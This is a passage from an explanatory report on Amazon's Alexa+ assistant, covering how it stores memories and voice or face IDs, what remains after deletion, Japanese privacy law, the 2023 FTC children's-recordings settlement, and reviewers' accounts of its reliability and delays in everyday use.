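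Alexa+ can learn such things when a user asks it to remember a fact, mentions a preference in passing or uploads a document. Amazon also keeps its own records, and says Alexa+ has information on what customers have bought, listened to and watched, where they have parcels sent and how they like to pay.

Suppose a parent says that a child called Haruto doesn't eat green peppers. Amazon's software turns the recording into text and saves the fact. When the parent asks for a dinner idea weeks later, the software has to find the fact, identify it as relevant and add it to the model's prompt. The model can then suggest a dish without peppers. Choosing which memories to include is presumably part of Amazon's context engineering.

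The software could save the dislike under the wrong child, or fail to retrieve it. Haruto may then leave his dinner, but the same mistake with an allergy could make him ill. In its American terms, Amazon warns that Alexa may get things wrong and says it doesn't guarantee accurate answers, so a family should check every recipe for allergens itself.

A memory can also go out of date. If Haruto starts to like peppers, the parent can tell Alexa+, but the old fact may still be stored. Amazon uses the term "notes" for what customers explicitly ask Alexa+ to remember, and customers can review these in the privacy section of the Alexa app. Amazon is less clear about how to find and correct a preference that Alexa+ picked up from conversation.

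#### What remains after a deletion

Deleting the recording in which the parent mentioned peppers doesn't necessarily delete the preference, because Amazon treats the two as separate pieces of information. It treats much of the other information it stores the same way.

| What the customer deletes | What Amazon may still keep |
|---|---|
| A recording, its transcript or a typed request | Preferences, notes, reminders, shopping lists, uploaded files and records of what Alexa did |
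| An uploaded document | Text and summaries taken from it, descriptions of its images, and calendar entries |
| The history of connected appliances | Their names and types, and recordings of requests to control them |
| A voice ID learned in conversation | The recordings of that conversation, until the customer deletes them too |
| Data that Amazon has already used for training | The trained models |

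If a parent uploads a picture of a school trip schedule and later deletes it, the child's travel dates may remain in the extracted text and the calendar.

Amazon warns that notes may also be accessible to anyone using the household's Alexa devices. Someone could find a note about their own birthday present, for example, or a visitor could learn the alarm code.

### Voice ID and visual ID

Voice ID lets Alexa+ call people by name and use their calendar or music. A person creates a voice ID by saying phrases that Alexa supplies or just by talking to it. Amazon makes an acoustic model, which is a numerical description of how the voice sounds, then stores it in the cloud and updates it over time.

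Visual ID recognizes people by their faces. Amazon turns pictures of a person's face into numbers, and the device can then show that person's own reminders and news when they come near. Visual ID needs an Echo with a camera, so it does not work on the Echo Time or on speakers such as the Echo Dot.

Amazon deletes a voice ID or visual ID if it hasn't recognized the person for 18 months. Customers can delete either one sooner. Deleting a visual ID also removes the pictures it is based on.

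Voice ID doesn't work with the strictest privacy setting, which is to save no recordings. If customers choose that setting, Amazon deletes the voice IDs on their account. Voice ID may also stop working if Amazon automatically deletes the recordings it used to learn a voice.

#### Similar voices

Software that recognizes voices generally measures how closely a new recording matches each stored voice model, and accepts the best match if it is close enough. Amazon's figures aren't public, but invented ones show how the software could mistake one person for another. Suppose it scores each match out of 100 and requires at least 80. An elder sister normally scores 88 against her own model and 84 against her younger sister's. One morning she has a cold and scores 82 against her own model but still 84 against her sister's, so Alexa+ reads out her sister's calendar.

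Raising the minimum to 86 would prevent this mistake, but Alexa+ would then not recognize the elder sister at all that morning. A higher minimum makes Alexa+ confuse family members less often but fail to recognize them more often. Confusing them is a minor problem when Alexa+ plays music but a serious one when it sends an absence notice from a parent's email account.

#### Guests

A guest can speak to the Echo without a voice ID. The guest's request goes to Amazon and appears in the history of the household's account, where the account holder can play it back. Under the American terms, the account holder accepts the conditions for everyone else who uses Alexa on that account, so Amazon doesn't ask guests to accept them.

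Guests may also be able to buy things. In the United States, Amazon turns on voice purchasing by default, and orders use the account's usual payment method and address. The account holder can switch it off or require a code, but the buyer has to say the code aloud, so anyone in the room can hear it.

#### Children

Amazon Kids is a restricted mode with parental controls and no voice purchasing. A parent can create a voice ID for a child, so a shared speaker switches to this mode when the child talks. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may not always recognize the child, in which case the parental controls don't apply.

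Parents can avoid this by turning on Amazon Kids for the whole device. Everyone who uses that speaker then gets the children's version, which suits a child's bedroom but not the kitchen.

### From the speaker to the privacy dashboard

An Echo listens for its wake word on the device by comparing sounds with a stored pattern. It normally doesn't save audio or send any to Amazon until it finds a match. Then a blue light comes on and the Echo starts sending audio, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word.

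Amazon's servers then check for the wake word again with more powerful software. If they don't detect it, they end the transmission, which catches some false alarms, such as the name "Alex", but not all. If they do detect it, they make a transcript, carry out the request and save the exchange.

Alexa+ changes when an Echo listens. Follow Up Mode lets customers make another request without repeating the wake word. With the earlier Alexa, they could choose to turn it on. Amazon turns it on for everyone who joins Alexa+, and it stays on if they leave the service. In this mode, an Echo may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up request. If a parent asks about the weather and then talks to a child about a bad school report, Amazon may receive the beginning of that conversation too.

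On some Echo Shows, a person who faces the screen can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word. Customers can turn off Follow Up Mode in the settings or by voice. A button on the Echo cuts the power to the microphones and turns on a red light.

Customers can use the privacy dashboard to play recordings, read transcripts of their requests and see Alexa's answers. Amazon groups related requests, such as several questions about a trip to Paris, into a "chat". If Alexa+ has turned on the wrong lamp, the transcript may show whether it misheard the room name.

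The earlier Alexa could delete recordings in response to requests such as "Delete everything I said today", but Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* states that this doesn't work with Alexa+. Customers have to use the app or the website instead. On an Echo, they can start by asking "What are my privacy settings?", according to Amazon's *Change Your Alexa Privacy Settings*.

#### How long Amazon keeps recordings

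American customers can delete recordings by hand or choose one of three automatic settings:

| Setting | Voice recordings | Transcripts and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Deleted 3 months after the last request in the chat | The same |
| 18 months | Deleted 18 months after the last request in the chat | The same |
| Don't save recordings | Deleted after Amazon has processed the request | Deleted 30 days after the last request in the chat |

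Since the period starts with the last request, recordings from a long chat can be kept for longer than the setting suggests. If a family begins planning a holiday on 10 January and adds a question to the same chat on 10 March, the three-month setting keeps the January recordings until about 10 June, five months after the first one.

In the browser version at Alexa.com, by contrast, Amazon transcribes speech in the cloud, deletes the audio and treats the text like a typed request.

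Amazon particularly wants to hear about faults during Early Access. If a customer gives feedback by saying "Alexa, report an issue" or clicking the thumbs-down icon, Amazon keeps a copy of the related text even if the customer later deletes the chat.

If people who moved to Japan changed the national Amazon shop that their Alexa device uses, they have to delete their history separately for each shop.

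#### Whether speech can stay in the home

Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the Echo turn their speech into text itself and send Amazon only the text. Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa+* reported that Amazon emailed users to say it was ending the setting. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* pointed out that the change also affected people who didn't join Alexa+.

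The setting was apparently available only to American customers who used Alexa in English on one of three Echo models. If so, Japanese households never had it, and its removal in March 2025 did not affect them. They have no equivalent now, because with "Don't save recordings" Amazon still receives the audio before deleting it.

Some Echo devices can switch supported lights and plugs on and off without an internet connection, but they still send the recording to Amazon once they are back online. The Echo detects whether someone is in the room using on-device processing, and no audio leaves the device, but it notifies Amazon's servers that it has detected a person.

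### Training, advertising and data from appliances

In the United States, Amazon uses customers' conversations with Alexa to train its AI models. Employees or contractors also review what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample", for example to check whether Alexa mistook "Austin" for "Boston". Amazon argues that it needs real recordings to learn how people with different accents speak. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Japan, where pitch and vocabulary vary by region. Customers can restrict this use of their voice recordings in the dashboard.

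Conversations can also influence advertising. Someone who asks for recipe ideas might later see ads for cooking utensils. American customers can opt out of interest-based ads, but they will still see other ads, and Alexa+ will keep making personal recommendations.

Outside companies can offer services, which Amazon calls skills, through Alexa. These companies don't receive voice recordings, but they may receive the text of a request and, with Alexa+, other relevant information. In Amazon's example, a customer talks about snorkelling gear and beaches, then asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Amazon tells the service about the holiday plans so that the playlist suits them.

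Connected appliances can send Amazon information even when nobody speaks. If someone adjusts a thermostat by hand, Amazon may receive the new temperature so that Alexa+ can answer questions about it correctly. Over several months, such data can reveal when a family gets up, goes out and goes to bed. Customers can view the last 30 days of this history in the app, which also lets them check on other people in the home. They can have Amazon delete the history after 3 or 18 months, though Amazon may keep a summary, for example that a certain light is often on in the evening.

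In its American terms, Amazon advises people who don't want the company to use sensitive information not to "share it with Alexa". This advice is hard to follow in a living room, where one family member may share something about another.

### What Japanese law requires

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information also covers foreign companies that handle the data of people in Japan to supply them with goods or services. A company has to specify why it uses personal data, keep to that purpose and protect the data. It generally needs consent before it shares the data with another company, with exceptions for contractors, among others. Additional conditions apply if the recipient is abroad. This is relevant to Alexa because the American terms allow Amazon to store information outside the customer's country.

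Numerical data about a face or voice counts as personal information on its own if it can identify someone, as visual ID and voice ID are designed to do. Medical history has stronger protection, and a company normally needs consent to collect it. A dislike of green peppers is ordinary personal data, but a conversation about an illness or prescription may qualify for the stronger protection.

People can ask a company to disclose the data it holds about them and to correct mistakes. They can also demand that it stop using the data or delete it, but only in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it. These rights belong to each person, not just the account holder, but they may be hard to use in a shared home. For example, a grandparent without an Amazon account may not know what Alexa+ has stored.

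Under guidance from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, a parent or guardian generally has to give consent for children up to about age 12 to 15. In its review of the law, which began in 2023, the commission also considered stricter rules for children's data and facial data.

### The 2023 settlement over children's recordings

In May 2023, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of breaking the American law on children's online privacy. The commission said Amazon had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default, and had sometimes kept the transcripts when parents asked it to delete the recordings. The commission also objected to Amazon's use of the recordings to improve its software.

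Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case, so no court decided whether the accusations were true. It denied breaking the law and said it had designed its children's service to comply. The settlement required Amazon to delete children's inactive accounts and barred it from improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete.

Amazon now removes American children's profiles after 18 months without activity, unless the parent opts out, and lets parents delete transcripts as well as recordings. It still uses children's requests to train its models, but says it doesn't sell children's personal information. The settlement applied American law, so Japanese parents have to rely on Japanese law and Amazon's terms for Japan instead.

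## How well Alexa+ works in everyday use

Five weeks after Early Access opened, there is apparently no independent test of Alexa+ in a Japanese home. Japanese journalists covered the launch widely but mostly wrote about prices, devices and Amazon's demonstrations. The best evidence about daily use comes from the United States and Europe, where some households have had Alexa+ for months.

### Reports from Japan

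ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) is typical of the Japanese coverage in that it announces Alexa+ without testing it. The website published it at midnight on 29 October, the day Early Access began, which left no time to try the service. CoRRiENTE saw Alexa+ in use, but in rooms that Amazon had built and equipped for the purpose.

A demonstration with no visible mistakes is weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. In the longest stage dialogue in Tokyo, Mai Maruyama made ten requests and Alexa+ gave a plausible answer to each. An assistant that failed one request in ten would still handle ten in a row correctly about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even without a rehearsal.

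Some answers also may not have been as good as they sounded. Maruyama asked to be told when to fry the pork, and Alexa+ replied that it would set a timer. Nobody had said for how long, so it was unclear whether the timer would go off at the right moment.

One of the new devices, a bedside clock, has been independently reviewed abroad. In *Amazon Echo Time Review*, published on 19 November, De Looper (2026) found it rather expensive but noted that its touchscreen lets it do things the Echo Dot can't. The review was written for American buyers, so it doesn't show how well the clock understands Japanese.

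### The five testers Amazon presented

According to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, Amazon also presented comments from five people in its Japanese test programme. Three praised the school trip upload, the combined command for the air conditioner and fan, and the recipe that took account of personal tastes. A fourth could find films without remembering the title, by naming the lead actor or giving a vague description.

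The fifth tester said the intonation of some words was slightly odd at first but had improved the next time. She expected the assistant to keep getting better.

Amazon hasn't said how many people took part or how many were satisfied. It could have found five enthusiastic testers even if only, say, 20 out of 200 had liked Alexa+, so the presentation doesn't show what most testers thought. People who volunteer for a test programme are also probably keener on Alexa than most customers, and more patient with its faults.

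The comment about intonation is the most informative, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. The improvement is harder to interpret, because Amazon may have corrected the pronunciation, or the software may just have happened to say the same words better the second time.

### An American family's first months

The most detailed account of everyday use is *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, a review by Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. The review is undated but describes the American trial in the last months of 2025. The reviewer, Daniel Wroclawski, got access that October and used Alexa+ with his family, mainly on a four-year-old Echo Show 15 in the kitchen. He has more than 70 connected devices at home.

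Wroclawski liked the home controls best. He could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's official name, and when he said the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan. He also asked it to switch on the garden lights if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night. Alexa+ created a routine to do this and reasonably set the hours as 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

The earlier Alexa had trouble with his five-year-old son's pauses, repeated words and "ums", but Alexa+ understood the boy almost every time and answered at length, with pictures and videos.

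The faults were scattered across several functions:

- Alexa+ gave the wrong day for a forecast snowstorm.
- For weeks it did not recognize a motorized curtain that Wroclawski had added to the app. Then it suddenly did.
- It recalled an apple pie recipe from an uploaded photograph with the exact quantities. Two weeks later it had no idea what he was talking about, and found the recipe only after some prompting.
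- When he ordered a car through Uber, it got both his home address and the destination wrong.

The last fault is the most worrying. Wroclawski wondered whether he had entered his address incorrectly, but when he asked Alexa+ for it, the answer was right. Alexa+ hadn't used that address in the order. The same mistake with a food delivery would send it to another building, so users who have checked their stored details would still need to check each action before Alexa+ takes it.

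Wroclawski still thought Alexa+ was much better than the earlier version and stopped moving his smart home to another company's system. He was much less happy with the phone app, which he found slow and clumsy, and with the irrelevant advertisements that fill the Echo Show's screen.

### Opposite verdicts on home control

Martin Thalberg, a German customer, came to the opposite conclusion and gave up on Alexa+ after a week, as described in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (5 November 2026). Thalberg had used Alexa for years, with several Echo devices around the house, and got into the German trial by buying a new one.

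Alexa+ seemed very slow to carry out even simple light commands. It mixed up rooms, groups and devices, or no longer recognized them. When Thalberg named a lamp and the desired brightness, Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. Thalberg would rather have been told, as before, that Alexa didn't know how to help than have it misunderstand simple commands.

Wroclawski's earlier Alexa had become so unreliable that he was already replacing it, whereas Thalberg's had worked well. The two writers also used different languages and appliances. Thalberg's article is a short opinion piece that doesn't count successes and failures.

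People who disagree about how well Alexa+ works may have had similar failure rates. If a family makes 20 requests a day and 5 percent fail, it will average one failure a day, or seven a week. Someone who mainly enjoys the new abilities may call these glitches, while someone who only wants the lights to come on may call the product unusable, especially if the earlier version failed once a week.

Thalberg's complaint is particularly relevant to Japan, where people use Alexa far more to control appliances than to ask questions. It is also recent, coming six months into Amazon's German trial and more than a year and a half after American customers began using Alexa+.

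### Wrong facts and a deleted timer

In Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?*, a home test published on 28 June 2026, Bernhard Rotter found that Alexa+ nearly always had an answer, even to complicated questions, and asked for clarification when something was unclear. It produced a vegetarian moussaka recipe but read the dashes in the ingredient list as minus signs, so the recipe began with "minus 500 grams of potatoes".

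Another mistake was less obvious. Rotter asked how deep Lake Neufeld in Austria was, and Alexa+ confidently answered that it was only a few metres deep. It is 24 metres deep. Rotter suspected that Alexa+ had confused it with the much shallower Lake Neusiedl, and would probably have missed the error without knowing that people dive in Lake Neufeld.

When Rotter typed the question into the app to document the mistake, the answer was correct every time. A correct answer on a second attempt therefore doesn't show that the spoken answer was correct. The fault may occur only with spoken questions, because Alexa+ can mishear a name.

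Follow Up Mode caused another problem. Rotter set a timer while cooking and went on talking to relatives in the kitchen. A few minutes later Alexa+ deleted the timer, apparently after mistaking part of the conversation for a request. It said something at the time, but nobody paid attention.

Accidentally cancelling a timer means a burnt dinner at worst. But the example shows that overheard speech can cancel things as well as start them, and a cancellation is easier to miss because nothing happens afterwards. People who mostly give single commands can avoid the problem by turning Follow Up Mode off.

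In *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, Hood (July 2026) reported that some users had found the wrong date or time on their reminders. Hood recommended the service but advised readers to check each reminder in the app, which removes much of the convenience of setting it by voice.

### Delay

Slow replies are among the most persistent complaints. *Alexa+ alla prova* (Moauro, 2026), an Italian test from 14 June, called speed the weak point. Two weeks later, Rotter reported that simple commands took noticeably longer on older devices. The wait was only a few seconds, but users of the earlier Alexa were used to an almost immediate response.

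Amazon says the newest Echo devices solve this problem, and some of Notebookcheck's readers agreed. That would help the many Japanese customers who join the trial by buying a new device. T3's *I've been using Alexa+ for two weeks*, an enthusiastic British review from spring 2026, also involved a newer Echo Show model.

The evidence is mixed, however. Thalberg had bought a new device and still complained that lights were slow to respond. But Thalberg also owned several older devices and didn't say which were slow. Wroclawski used an old Echo Show and didn't mention slow replies. A newer Echo can process some of the sound faster, but it still has to wait for the language model in Amazon's data centre.

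### Talkativeness and missing functions

Early American testers often found Alexa+ both charming and tiring. Engadget's *Alexa+ preview* calls it smarter but also "needier". When the reviewer asked what to consider in a review, Alexa+ suggested its natural voice and emotional intelligence, then added its personality and humour. TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access*, also from 2025, describes an assistant that is willing to chat endlessly, with a mix of pleasant surprises and frustrating bugs.

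Reply length matters more in speech than on a screen because a listener can't skip to the end. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 English words a minute, a 50-word answer takes 20 seconds. In July 2026, Hood still listed excessive chattiness among users' complaints, though other users liked the more human conversation.

The first version also lacked some features Amazon had announced. Digital Trends' *Amazon’s next-gen Alexa+ assistant is here, with a few missing tricks* reported at the start of the American trial that Alexa+ couldn't yet identify family members by voice to assign them tasks, or order food from Grubhub in conversation. Later in 2025, Tom's Guide's *I’ve been using Alexa+ for 3 months* was largely positive, but called fully autonomous tasks and work across several apps "only half-baked". Del Rey's *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (July 2025)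 was similarly restrained.

Customers lost other functions when they switched from the earlier Alexa. *'I don't want an assistant with attitude'*, a brief digest of a press report from early 2026, reports that users missed having Alexa read their Kindle books aloud. A digest is a weak source, but Hood also wrote that some people missed old functions.

Amazon has fixed some of these problems, so the older reviews describe a less complete product than the one that reached Japan.

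| Problem | Where and when | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| No voice ID for family tasks | United States, spring 2025 | Amazon now offers voice ID |
| No food orders from Grubhub | United States, spring 2025 | Available since March 2026 |
| Uploads to the app didn't work | United States, autumn 2025 | Working by the time of the Consumer Reports review |
| Wrong addresses in an Uber order | United States, late 2025 | No reported fix |
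| No reading aloud of Kindle books | United States, early 2026 | No reported fix |
| Follow Up Mode picked up other people's talk | Notebookcheck, June 2026 | Still on by default, but customers can turn it off |
| Wrong dates or times for reminders | United States, by July 2026 | No reported fix |
| Slow replies | Several countries, 2025 and 2026 | Still a complaint in Germany in November 2026 |

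Amazon has evidently added missing functions faster than it has made existing ones dependable. This is unsurprising, because it is easy to tell whether a new delivery partner works with Alexa+, while a fault that appears once in 50 requests is hard to find and even harder to prove fixed.

### What Amazon's engagement figures measure

When Alexa+ became generally available in the United States in February 2026, Amazon (2026) said that customers were interacting with it "more than twice as much overall". Amazon had given three other figures about a month earlier, and Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) confirms that the purchase figure is a comparison with the original Alexa.

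| What Amazon counted | Reported increase | What Amazon left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions overall | More than double | Whether each sentence counts or only each request |
| Conversations | Double | When one conversation ends and the next begins |
| Purchases | Triple | How many there were before |
| Recipe requests | Five times as many | Whether a follow-up question counts as another request |

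More interactions don't necessarily mean that Alexa+ gets more done. Suppose a household used to give the earlier Alexa ten commands a day, and nine worked. It now gives Alexa+ the same ten, but only eight work at first. The household repeats the other two, and one works. Household members also answer four clarifying questions and make four remarks just to chat. They now have 20 interactions a day instead of ten, but Alexa+ still completes only nine tasks.

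The average may also rise because dissatisfied people leave. For example, if 100 customers each interact with Alexa ten times a day, and then half return to the earlier version while the rest double their use, the average per Alexa+ user doubles but the total stays at 1,000 interactions a day. Amazon hasn't said whether it compared the same customers before and after, or how it counted those who left.

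Curiosity probably contributed as well, since people try out a new assistant and many in the American trial had asked to join it. A comparison after a year of use would be more convincing than one from the first few months.

Purchases are a better measure, because each one is a completed task. But the number may still be small after tripling. If one customer in 100 used to buy something by voice each month, for example, three now do. Some of these customers would otherwise have placed the same order on their phone. The figure shows that Alexa+ has made voice shopping more popular, which matters to Amazon, but a household benefits only if ordering by voice is easier or leads to a better purchase.

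None of these figures covers Japan or measures what Thalberg complained about. Amazon would have to publish the share of commands that Alexa+ carries out correctly on the first attempt, and how long it takes, to provide that measure.

### Going back to the earlier Alexa

In January 2026, Amazon began switching American Prime members to Alexa+ without asking them. According to *Amazon force-upgrades Prime members to Alexa+* (Çıtak, 2026), the devices showed a message that customers could return to the original Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

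Many users did not expect the upgrade to Alexa+. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* describes Reddit users who noticed only when Alexa behaved differently, and then looked for a way to undo it. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* lists complaints about the new voice, unsolicited responses and a feeling of being monitored. Others chose Alexa+ but still left it. Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members* describes trying it during the trial, hating it and returning to the original, which the article calls "much more useful".

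It is unclear how common this was, because Amazon didn't say in its February announcement how many people left the trial. Complaints on Reddit aren't a reliable way to estimate the number, since satisfied customers have little reason to search for an exit command. TechRadar's *We're definitely beta testing this technology* found users divided. Even if few people left, that would not prove the rest were satisfied, because some people never learn that they can go back.

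Japanese customers can probably return to the earlier Alexa too. Thalberg did so in Germany during Early Access, so the option isn't limited to the United States or to countries where the trial is over. But neither the option nor the phrase for using it has been confirmed for Japan. Amazon may also eventually withdraw the option, because keeping it means maintaining two versions of Alexa. Owners of the Echo Time would lose its sleep monitor by going back.

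If Amazon does what it did in the United States, it may automatically switch the remaining Prime members in Japan to Alexa+ around the end of the trial. Families who never asked for Alexa+ would then have to find out how to leave it.

### Which findings should apply in Japan

Delay probably will, because Japanese requests also have to go through a language model, and Japanese word order may even lengthen the wait.

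Alexa+ will probably also mix up rooms and appliances in Japan, because these errors depend more on the home's list of devices than on the language. A family can reduce the risk by giving lamps clearly different names and assigning each Echo to the right room. This doesn't always help. Alexa+ overlooked Wroclawski's curtain even though he had added it to the app.

Confident factual errors are just as likely in Japan, particularly about lesser-known places or places with similar names. For example, Tokyo and Hiroshima Prefecture each have a city called Fuchu, and a forecast for the wrong one would sound convincing. Timers may also get deleted when Follow Up Mode is on and several people are talking in the same room.

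The praise for speech recognition applies less readily to Japan. Wroclawski's son spoke English, and Japanese children hesitate with different sounds, such as *eeto* and *ano*, and leave out different words. Alexa+ may work equally well in a Japanese kitchen, but it would have to be tested there.

Foreign reviews don't help in judging how Alexa+ handles keigo, the honorific speech used in Japanese. A reply that an American finds too chatty may be just as long in Japanese, but it can also sound too familiar to a grandmother or too formal to a child. Complaints about tone in Japan may therefore differ within a family, even when everyone hears the same answer.

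Wroclawski had no trouble reserving a table through OpenTable, but the Japanese service will use Tabelog, so bookings may work differently. The Uber mistake is a reason for caution when Uber Eats arrives, though most Japanese addresses use a district and block number instead of a street name. A delivery to a block of flats also needs the right building and room number.
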